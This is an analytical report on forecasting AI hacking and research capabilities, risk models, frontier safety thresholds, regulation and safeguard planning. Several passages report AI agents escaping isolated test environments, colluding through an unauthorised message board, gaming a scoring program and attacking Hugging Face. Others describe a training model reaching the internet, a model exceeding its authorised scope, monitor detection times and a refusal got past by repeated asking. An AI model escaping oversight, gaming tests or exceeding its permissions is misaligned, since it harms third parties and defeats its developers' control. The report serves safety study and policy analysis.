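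For hacking, much of the useful information was in the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing the tool use raised it to 0.79. This is a problem for outside evaluators because companies often hide their models' reasoning. The judge beat the simple guess for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without seeing their reasoning, but that test covered only coding.

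The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Using models from late 2024 for comparison, the judge underestimated five reasoning models' ability in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of the error.

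This failure seems to come from models that work in a new way, the ones for which an early warning would be most valuable. Greater ability alone did not cause it, since the judge's errors in the main test were no larger for models far ahead of the earlier ones. In mathematics and science together, the judge did not beat the simple guess in four of the ten cases tested.

Even a perfect version of this method would predict only more test results. Evaluators could use it to predict whether a model with full marks on an easy hacking benchmark would also do well on a hard one, but not whether anyone would use that skill or whether a target could stop them.

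### Following a probability through a risk model

Risk modellers try to connect a score to damage by estimating each step in between. Many use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues sketch one for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Their network links AI's skill with language, the quality of email filters and other factors to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

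The sketch has no probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues cite a study that supplies some. In the study, 54% of people clicked a link in messages that AI had personalised, about as many as with messages from human experts. Only 12% clicked a link in ordinary phishing messages. The study also found that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 97.25% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones.

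The rest of the numbers have to be invented here. Suppose that AI personalises half of all phishing messages, and that a fifth of companies have a filter as good as Claude while the others have none. The network then works as follows:

- **Arrival:** The filter lets through 2.75% of messages at protected companies, and everything arrives at the others. Overall, 81% of messages arrive.
- **Clicks:** Half of the messages that arrive have a 54% chance of success and half have a 12% chance, so 33% of them succeed.
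- **Result:** 81% of 33% is 27%, so about one in four of all messages succeeds.

Without AI-written messages, the result would be 10%. With them, it would still be under 1% if every company had the filter. The invented share of protected companies therefore affects the result more than the measured skill of the AI. A model could get full marks for persuasive writing while the danger from phishing fell, at least until attackers learned to get around the filter.

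The network also works backwards, from outcomes to likely causes. If an employee has clicked on a phishing link, the chance that AI personalised the message is 82%, because those messages succeed more often. Analysts can use real incidents to update the network in this way, but they can't do the same with a fixed pass mark on a benchmark.

### Which numbers are measured and which are judged?

Murray and colleagues, a team led by SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, filled in nine such networks. They cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each network multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The table gives the team's starting values for ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers without help from AI.

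| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | Judgement about how many groups have the necessary skill |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | Judgement, after comparing three estimates |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Judgement about each step, informed by reports on companies' defences |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Mostly surveys of victims and industry data |

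Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the success rates at nine steps, all of which must succeed for an attack to work. Each step succeeds about 74% of the time on average. If AI raised the chance at every step by a tenth, to 81%, the overall chance would more than double to 15%, but it would rise only to 7% if AI helped that much with just one step. An AI that gets full marks on a benchmark for one skill may therefore change the risk very little, unless attackers usually fail at the step that needs that skill.

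The number of attempts involves a lot of guesswork. Estimates were 150 a year based on the group's working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the criminals motivated. Murray and colleagues chose 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. Varying only the number of attempts across that range changes the estimated annual damage from $38 million to $256 million. The cost data are firmer but far from exact. For companies of all sizes, estimates of the mean ransom payment range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the source and year, and some come from companies that sell protection.

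If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these ten groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are close enough to support the overall scale of the estimate, but not each input, because overestimating the number of attempts and underestimating the success rate could cancel out.

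The effect of AI is harder to check. Benchmark scores are measured, but there are no data on how much a given score changes an attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues therefore described benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asked experts what attackers could achieve with an AI able to solve them. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part. Because the work took so long, these nine covered only the network for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

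The simulated experts also covered the small-company case. The most likely annual damage was $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. Saturation roughly doubled the most likely value, but the 90% range around the higher figure runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, a factor of almost 100.

The $103 million is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, even though the figures are close, because the first is the peak of a very lopsided range of outcomes and the second is a product of single best guesses.

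Human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities for individual steps were usually within 6% of each other, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. One human expert gave a value only a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer however difficult the benchmark task was.

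Some of the links between scores and damage are also weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the model uses Cybench to estimate how AI affects the chance of getting a ransom, partly because Cybench includes cryptography. The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. The phishing network in Jackson and colleagues' sketch includes defences but has no numbers.

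Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two people who argue over whether a saturated benchmark is alarming may agree about what the AI can do and disagree only about how many more criminals would use it.

Risk models have worked well in engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The method works when engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail. Such a list is much harder to make for a general-purpose AI that people use in many settings, and a risk model cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of.

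### What real attacks add

Incidents, unlike benchmarks, are better evidence for a danger than against it. A successful attack proves that the danger exists, at least under the conditions in which it happened, but a lack of known attacks proves little because attackers hide and investigators may not recognise AI's role.

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 included the steps that a benchmark leaves out. People with hostile intent had access to a capable AI, its safeguards did not stop them in time, and they stole data from important targets. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even that later model completed only 55% of Cybench. A middling score was therefore not evidence that AI was unable to play a large part in a serious attack. Only a very low score on easy tasks could have been such evidence.

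The campaign doesn't show how much difference AI made. A state-backed group may have been able to break into the same targets without it, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic investigated misuse of its own products, so the case also provides little evidence of how many attackers use other companies' models or escape notice.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing risk models by checking whether they would have predicted such campaigns from earlier data. SaferAI's model of espionage by top state hackers does poorly on this test. Its calculations from October 2025 implied that AI at the time reduced the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead or hinder the hackers. A month later, Anthropic described the campaign, in which AI had done most of the tactical work.

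The campaign doesn't refute the model, which estimates average damage over many attacks, and the group may have been less skilled than the hackers in the model. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the reduction to overly narrow ranges in the simulated estimates. But the campaign is good evidence against the idea that AI would mainly hinder skilled hackers.

The test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 involved about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's investigation in August found that they had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on the company. In METR's view, they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

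A score would have been a poor record of that test. If an evaluator had scored the intrusion as a failure because it was cheating, the agents' measured hacking ability would have fallen even though they had just broken into a real company. The intrusion also showed how the agents behaved together and what they did without instructions, which a benchmark of separate tasks cannot measure.

The attack is also evidence about how well OpenAI's monitoring works. It lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. Because the test used reduced safeguards, the incident doesn't show how often OpenAI's public products would behave similarly.

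No person intended to attack Hugging Face, yet most risk models treat human intent as an essential step in an attack. All nine of SaferAI's networks start with human attackers and model how much AI helps them. Their damage estimates therefore leave out attacks that AI agents begin on their own, however high the agents' benchmark scores are.

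## Which thresholds have been set, and what happened when they were reached?

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, AFP reported. The finding had led OpenAI to pause some of its work, monitor its models more closely and restrict Astra's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI itself decided both that Astra had reached the level and that the safeguards were good enough.

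### Limits on ability and limits on risk

OpenAI's Critical level is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. A *risk threshold* limits expected harm, stated in terms of likelihood and severity. For example, a company might decide that a model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyber attack that does a billion dollars of damage. Its new model would add 3 points without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent nine in ten of these attacks, the model adds only 0.3 points and the company can release it, even though the model is just as capable as before. If criminals then steal the weights and run the model without safeguards, the added risk could return to 3 points.

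Companies define their thresholds by what a model can do and leave the acceptable level of risk to judgement. Google first checks whether a model has reached one of its thresholds. If it has, Google assesses whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but it gives no number for that level. California's Senate Bill 53 defines how severe a catastrophe has to be, but doesn't set the maximum probability that a risk threshold also needs.

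Some companies define a level by an outcome rather than a skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's first cyber level is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing every security update. An outcome is closer to real damage than a skill is, but the Forum notes that realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

### The levels for hacking

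Several companies revised their rules in 2026. OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the Astra decision used the April 2025 definitions. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training rules as still in progress. The newest version of Google's framework listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* in late July was from April 2026, and Google applied its levels to a new model in October. Anthropic's hacking level is worded below as the Forum recorded it in January, a month before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

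| Level | What the model can do | What decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Benchmarks and expert assessment | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Benchmarks and expert assessment | Safeguards during development too |
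| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Early-warning tests, expert assessment and outside evidence | A documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before outside release; stronger protection of the weights |
| Anthropic, cyber operations (January 2026) | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Specialised tests | Possible limited or phased release |

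Microsoft and OpenAI define "Critical" differently. Microsoft's Critical level includes giving a low-skilled person meaningful help to find and exploit major flaws. OpenAI's requires the model to work without people or to devise a new attack itself. A model that turned beginners into competent attackers could therefore reach Microsoft's Critical level but not OpenAI's.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, makes a similar objection. It calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high, and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. It nevertheless considers misuse by customers relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. That argument is reasonable for customers, but it doesn't cover stolen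 weights or a model that attacks someone during a test.

The Forum also notes that frameworks generally don't discuss the most skilled attackers, who may gain less from AI but could do the most harm. This is a considerable gap, because the campaign Anthropic uncovered in 2025 came from a Chinese state-sponsored group.

### The levels for AI research

| Level | What the model can do | What decides | What must follow |
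|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tests and judgement | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do research better than human scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Tests and the observed pace of progress | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
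| Google, acceleration level 1 | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tests and Google's own research pace | Security level 3; a case covering outside release and risky internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tests and Google's own research pace | Security level 4; the same kind of case |
| Anthropic, accelerated research | Make progress about twice as fast as before | Several indicators, including test scores | Extra precautions, explained in risk reports |

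Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks to develop in 2024. Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speed-up, would cut that to 10 weeks, while the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require 4 weeks. A company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the two companies don't necessarily measure progress in the same way or from the same starting date. Google's "substantially" could mean either level.

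Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights. Google recommends level 2 for hacking, with extra measures against disloyal staff and well-resourced criminals. It thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much to be justified, because automated defence could limit the damage from a stolen model. It recommends level 3 for accelerated AI research, where a thief could use the model to build a still more dangerous one. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the speed-up to depend also on a company's tools and working methods, which a thief wouldn't get by stealing the weights. For fully automated AI research, it recommends level 4, even though this would slow innovation. It also warns that such security does society little good unless the other leading developers adopt it.

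Google requires safeguards against misuse of a model that reaches its hacking level only before releasing the model outside the company. Its rules for AI research also cover risky internal use. A lower level, for models that might get around basic oversight, also requires regular reviews of internal use. The risk that a model hacks someone during its own development therefore falls mainly under Google's rules on loss of control.

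### A score rarely decides

None of the hacking levels is defined by a test score. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several tests with other evidence, because a single result is unlikely to show whether a model has reached a level. It also says the field doesn't yet know which combination is enough. Combining evidence is sensible because benchmarks can be contaminated or saturated, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check or predict.

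Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. That is appropriate if the threshold was too sensitive, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether Google changed it for that reason or because it had become inconvenient.

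Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for measurable commitments in the frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerns "key risk indicators", which are measurable signs that a risk has reached a certain level. Under these criteria, a company should pair each one with an indicator of whether its safeguards are strong enough, which it must meet if the risk reaches that level.

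The study found few such rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve companies would score 54%, so closing many of the gaps doesn't require new science. The gap between the median and the best practice was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

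The study scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document describes. The scores also depend on the researchers' criteria for a good framework, which came largely from earlier work by their own organisation, SaferAI. Several of the documents have since changed, but the complaint about measurable conditions still applies to Google's April text and to the definitions OpenAI used for Astra.

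Even with a numerical threshold, it can be unclear whether it has been reached. Anthropic's threshold for research is a twofold speed-up. In November, METR estimated the speed-up at about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, which includes the threshold. For such a test to work, a company would also have to say what it will do in that situation. It could, for example, act once there is a 20% chance that the true figure is above two.

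thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, observes that companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then decide how the whole picture looks. This works if the people in charge respect the spirit of the rules, he argues, and fails completely if they want only the appearance of safety. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

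### When a test result changes a legal duty

Most public rules apply to companies based on their revenue or the size of their models. A finding that a model is good at hacking usually matters only indirectly.

| Rule | Who has duties | Can a capability result change them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes |
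| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Through the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, by similar measures of computing power and revenue | Through the developer's own framework |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The reported terms name no level of ability |

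The EU has the most direct link between a model's capabilities and its developer's legal obligations. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training used less computation than the Act's threshold. Developers can then show that they comply by signing the code of practice. Under the code, they define risk levels by what a model can do, estimate when their models will reach the next level, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. Reaching a level can therefore oblige a developer to strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back, but developers write the levels themselves.

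Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can therefore break the law if it reaches a capability level without providing the safeguards it promised for that level. According to Stelling and colleagues, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Vague wording lowers the legal risk further, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a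 promise to respond "as appropriate".

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers had to begin registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Like California's law, it requires large developers to describe their safety measures and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a score on hacking tests that determines whether a company is covered.

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, and its commitments apply regardless of what a company's models can do. They could still make capability thresholds more credible if the auditors are allowed to examine how a company decides whether a model has reached one.

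As a first step, OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence, from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

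thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's assessors receive only what each evaluation needs. In addition, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi accepts that the agreements may satisfy the accord, which shows how much less demanding the accord is than the pledge.

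### OpenAI goes from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High level for hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did this as a precaution and didn't claim to have proved that the model had reached that level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) calls for safeguards before a model at the High level is released. OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful requests, added programs that look for misuse, and investigated suspicious accounts.

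These rules required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so they didn't require any for the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI had never placed at that level. The attack took place in a research environment that lacked the safeguards OpenAI was using for its public products. In OpenAI's retrospective tests, those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

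OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewing each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on its newest models intended for release. Until July it had not monitored every training run and test that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all of them when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

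The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it watches. The expense of safety measures on this scale may tempt a company to interpret a vague threshold narrowly.

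Astra's test results arrived soon after the Hugging Face attack, in which the model was not involved. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level, it had seen only a few days of strong results. It tightened security, paused some work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting on "cannot rule out" means that a model has to be shown to be safe, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for certainty. This gave it an extra 25 days before the formal decision.

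Under the Preparedness Framework, a company at the Critical level should halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response was more selective. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements, much of the rest waited for more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had complied with the framework, because it was writing the requirements while deciding which work met them. It arguably did comply, since it specified the safeguards before letting each kind of work resume.

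In September, too, the decision rested on more than scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two zero-days.

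Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. This is much better evidence than a saturated score, because the targets were real and the flaws were new. OpenAI concluded that all of this evidence together met the definition, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and generalising from two products to many required judgement.

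OpenAI decided it could release Astra because the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. On requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If five attempts each had the same independent chance of success, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 36% of the time, compared with 93% for Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can stop a request the model accepts, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would be weak protection at the Critical level.

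OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as the company's earlier agents had at Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. In the tests that imitated the original benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

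The process can be criticised because OpenAI assessed its own model and safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that management makes the final decisions. OpenAI published its conclusions that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient on the same day, before releasing the full technical report. However, the definition is loose enough that a company that wanted only to avoid trouble could have kept calling Astra High.

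### Further pauses after Astra

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got access to the live internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The new monitoring was much faster than OpenAI's response in July, when the company found out that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. But the isolation had failed again. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

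In a simulation of the July incident, the improved monitoring would have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied this incident closely while improving the system, so the simulation was an easier test than a new kind of escape would be. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI had not arranged it.

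OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A threshold based on ability alone would miss this behaviour, even though a model that ignores its instructions can be more dangerous than a more capable one that follows them.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI says it reviews both models and safeguards before moving from training to internal use, and again before outside release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and keeps testing the barriers by having its strongest models try to escape. This approach depends less on a single label than the 2025 rules did, but it still leaves most decisions to the company. An internal advisory group "may" review those decisions, and a committee of the board of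 OpenAI's foundation oversees them.

### Anthropic ends its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Under the new rule, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

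Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will determine how fast AI advances. The company that stops also can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. If three developers are equally far ahead and one of them pauses, a dangerous ability might arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause.

But each of the three developers can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The unconditional pledge was valuable partly because competitors and governments could rely on it. Under the new rule, they would have to judge whether Anthropic's lead was "significant", and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

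Like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI consider what their competitors release. Google may be more willing to release a model if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's model would then add little danger. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry. Once one company releases a dangerous model, the next release looks less harmful, even if every company would have preferred stricter rules for all.

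OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for other companies. But the two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, totalled only 25 days, about a fifth of the four months that METR's time horizons have recently taken to double. The pauses don't show what a company would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build.

### Limited releases by Anthropic and Google

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's hacking ability would be useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important software first. Organisations that were not selected had to wait for others to repair the software they used. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that the rollout caused disagreement with the US government, which feared misuse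 by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

Defenders probably had only a short head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did that spring. Delaying access to one model stops protecting defenders once another model with the same abilities is widely available. Rival models with similar abilities also make it hard to say when Anthropic has the "significant lead" that a pause would now depend on.

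Google followed a similar course with Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. It gave the model first to trusted defenders in its Fairwind programme and gave the US government early access under a voluntary process. Paying customers were to get access next, followed by a wider release. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes, Google concluded that it could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "approaching" the critical level for hacking. That finding was weaker than OpenAI's about Astra, but it led to similar restrictions. Google reached it before anyone had established that the model was at the critical level, which is when restricting access can do the most good.

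On AI research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast. Both findings may be right, because the companies could be using AI differently. But Google has not said how large a speed-up would count as substantial, so it could later report a moderate acceleration without having to say it had reached its threshold.

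## How should a forecast date shape a plan?

Monitoring systems, access controls and secure servers take months to build. A developer that starts on them only when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold must either pause or carry on without protection. A safeguard's *lead time* is the time it takes to put in place. Planners should choose the earliest date on which they want to be ready for models to cross the threshold, and start work one lead time before it. That date should be well before the median forecast, because there is an even chance that models will have crossed the threshold by the median date.

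### Counting back from the early date

Suppose the best models can do tasks that take an expert three hours, and a developer would consider them dangerous once they can do 48-hour tasks, which is four doublings away. If a forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates of the doubling time are 2.5, 4 and 8 months, models would reach 48-hour tasks in 10, 16 or 32 months.

The safeguard takes six months to build. A developer that aims to finish by the median date, month 16, starts in month 10 and has a 50% chance of being late. To cut that chance to about 10%, it has to start in month 4 and finish by month 10.

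If work starts in month 4, the safeguard is ready 6 months before anyone needs it if horizons double every 4 months, and 22 months before if they double every 8 months. Until it is needed, the developer has to pay for its upkeep, and the safeguard may slow down useful work. The kind of model it was designed for may also have gone out of use by the time it is needed.

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let L be the cost of each month of being late, E the cost of each month of being early, and p the chance that models cross before the safeguard is ready. Finishing a month sooner saves L if models have already crossed and costs E if they haven't. The best finishing date is where the two balance:

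p × L = (1 − p) × E, so p = E / (L + E)

Accepting a 10% chance of being late is right if being a month late (L) is nine times as bad as being a month early (E). If the two are equally bad, the median is the right date. For a safeguard against a catastrophe, L might be 99 times E, and the developer should accept only a 1% chance of being late.

These percentages are accurate only if the forecaster's ranges are well calibrated. In AI Digest's survey, only 65% of the 80% ranges for revenue and public concern contained the result. If a forecaster is that overconfident and errs equally in both directions, models will cross the threshold before the forecast's 10th-percentile date about 17% of the time, rather than 10%.

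Some safeguards take so long to prepare that the start date given by the rule has already passed. If this safeguard took 12 months, the developer should have started two months ago. Starting now would leave roughly a 20% chance of being late, so the developer might also prepare a cruder measure, such as limiting a model to a few trusted users.

Dividing the work can also help. Suppose the six months consist of four months of cheap design and two months of expensive installation. The developer starts designing in month 4 and decides about installation in month 8. By then, the models' horizon has grown from 3 hours to about 28 if it doubles every 2.5 months, but only to 6 if it doubles every 8 months. Even an imprecise measurement can usually distinguish those two cases, so the developer can put off installation if progress is slow.

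### Building tests for models that don't exist yet

A test also has a lead time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from November 10 to 13. Models kept improving during those five months, so a test that takes that long to prepare needs tasks longer than today's limit. The table shows how much longer they must be for different doubling times.

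| Doubling time | To be at the models' limit when the test is finished | To last a further year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 4.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 12 times |
| 2.5 months | 4 times | about 110 times |

AISI estimated in February that the limit of what the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a builder spends five months on a test aimed at twice the current limit, the best models will be able to solve about half of it when it is finished. If progress is twice as fast, as AISI's spring results suggested, the limit will more than quadruple in those five months and the test will be too easy when it opens.

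Much longer tasks bring other problems. AISI estimated that the best models, given a large token budget, had an 80% horizon of roughly 14 hours. Twelve times that is 168 hours, or about a month of expert work. Timing a person on one such task takes a month, and if this adds two months to the building time, the tasks have to be about 16 times today's limit instead of 12. On a test with only month-long tasks, models would also score near zero for most of the first year, so evaluators would learn little about how close models were to solving it.

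A better design spreads the tasks out, for instance at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times today's limit, so that some are always informative. Evaluators can also plan ways to make an existing test harder later. For example, adding a team of human defenders to Zero Energy would make it considerably harder, and might take less time than building a new network.

### How long do defenders have?

A company defending its own network needs to know when attackers will have an ability, which may be months after a developer first has it. If the leading developers keep the ability behind safeguards, the important date may be when an open-weight model also has it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls this delay "preparation time" for defenders.

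AISI tested open-weight models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at the tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.

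The open-weight models cost less to run and had few effective safeguards. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another of these models, sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

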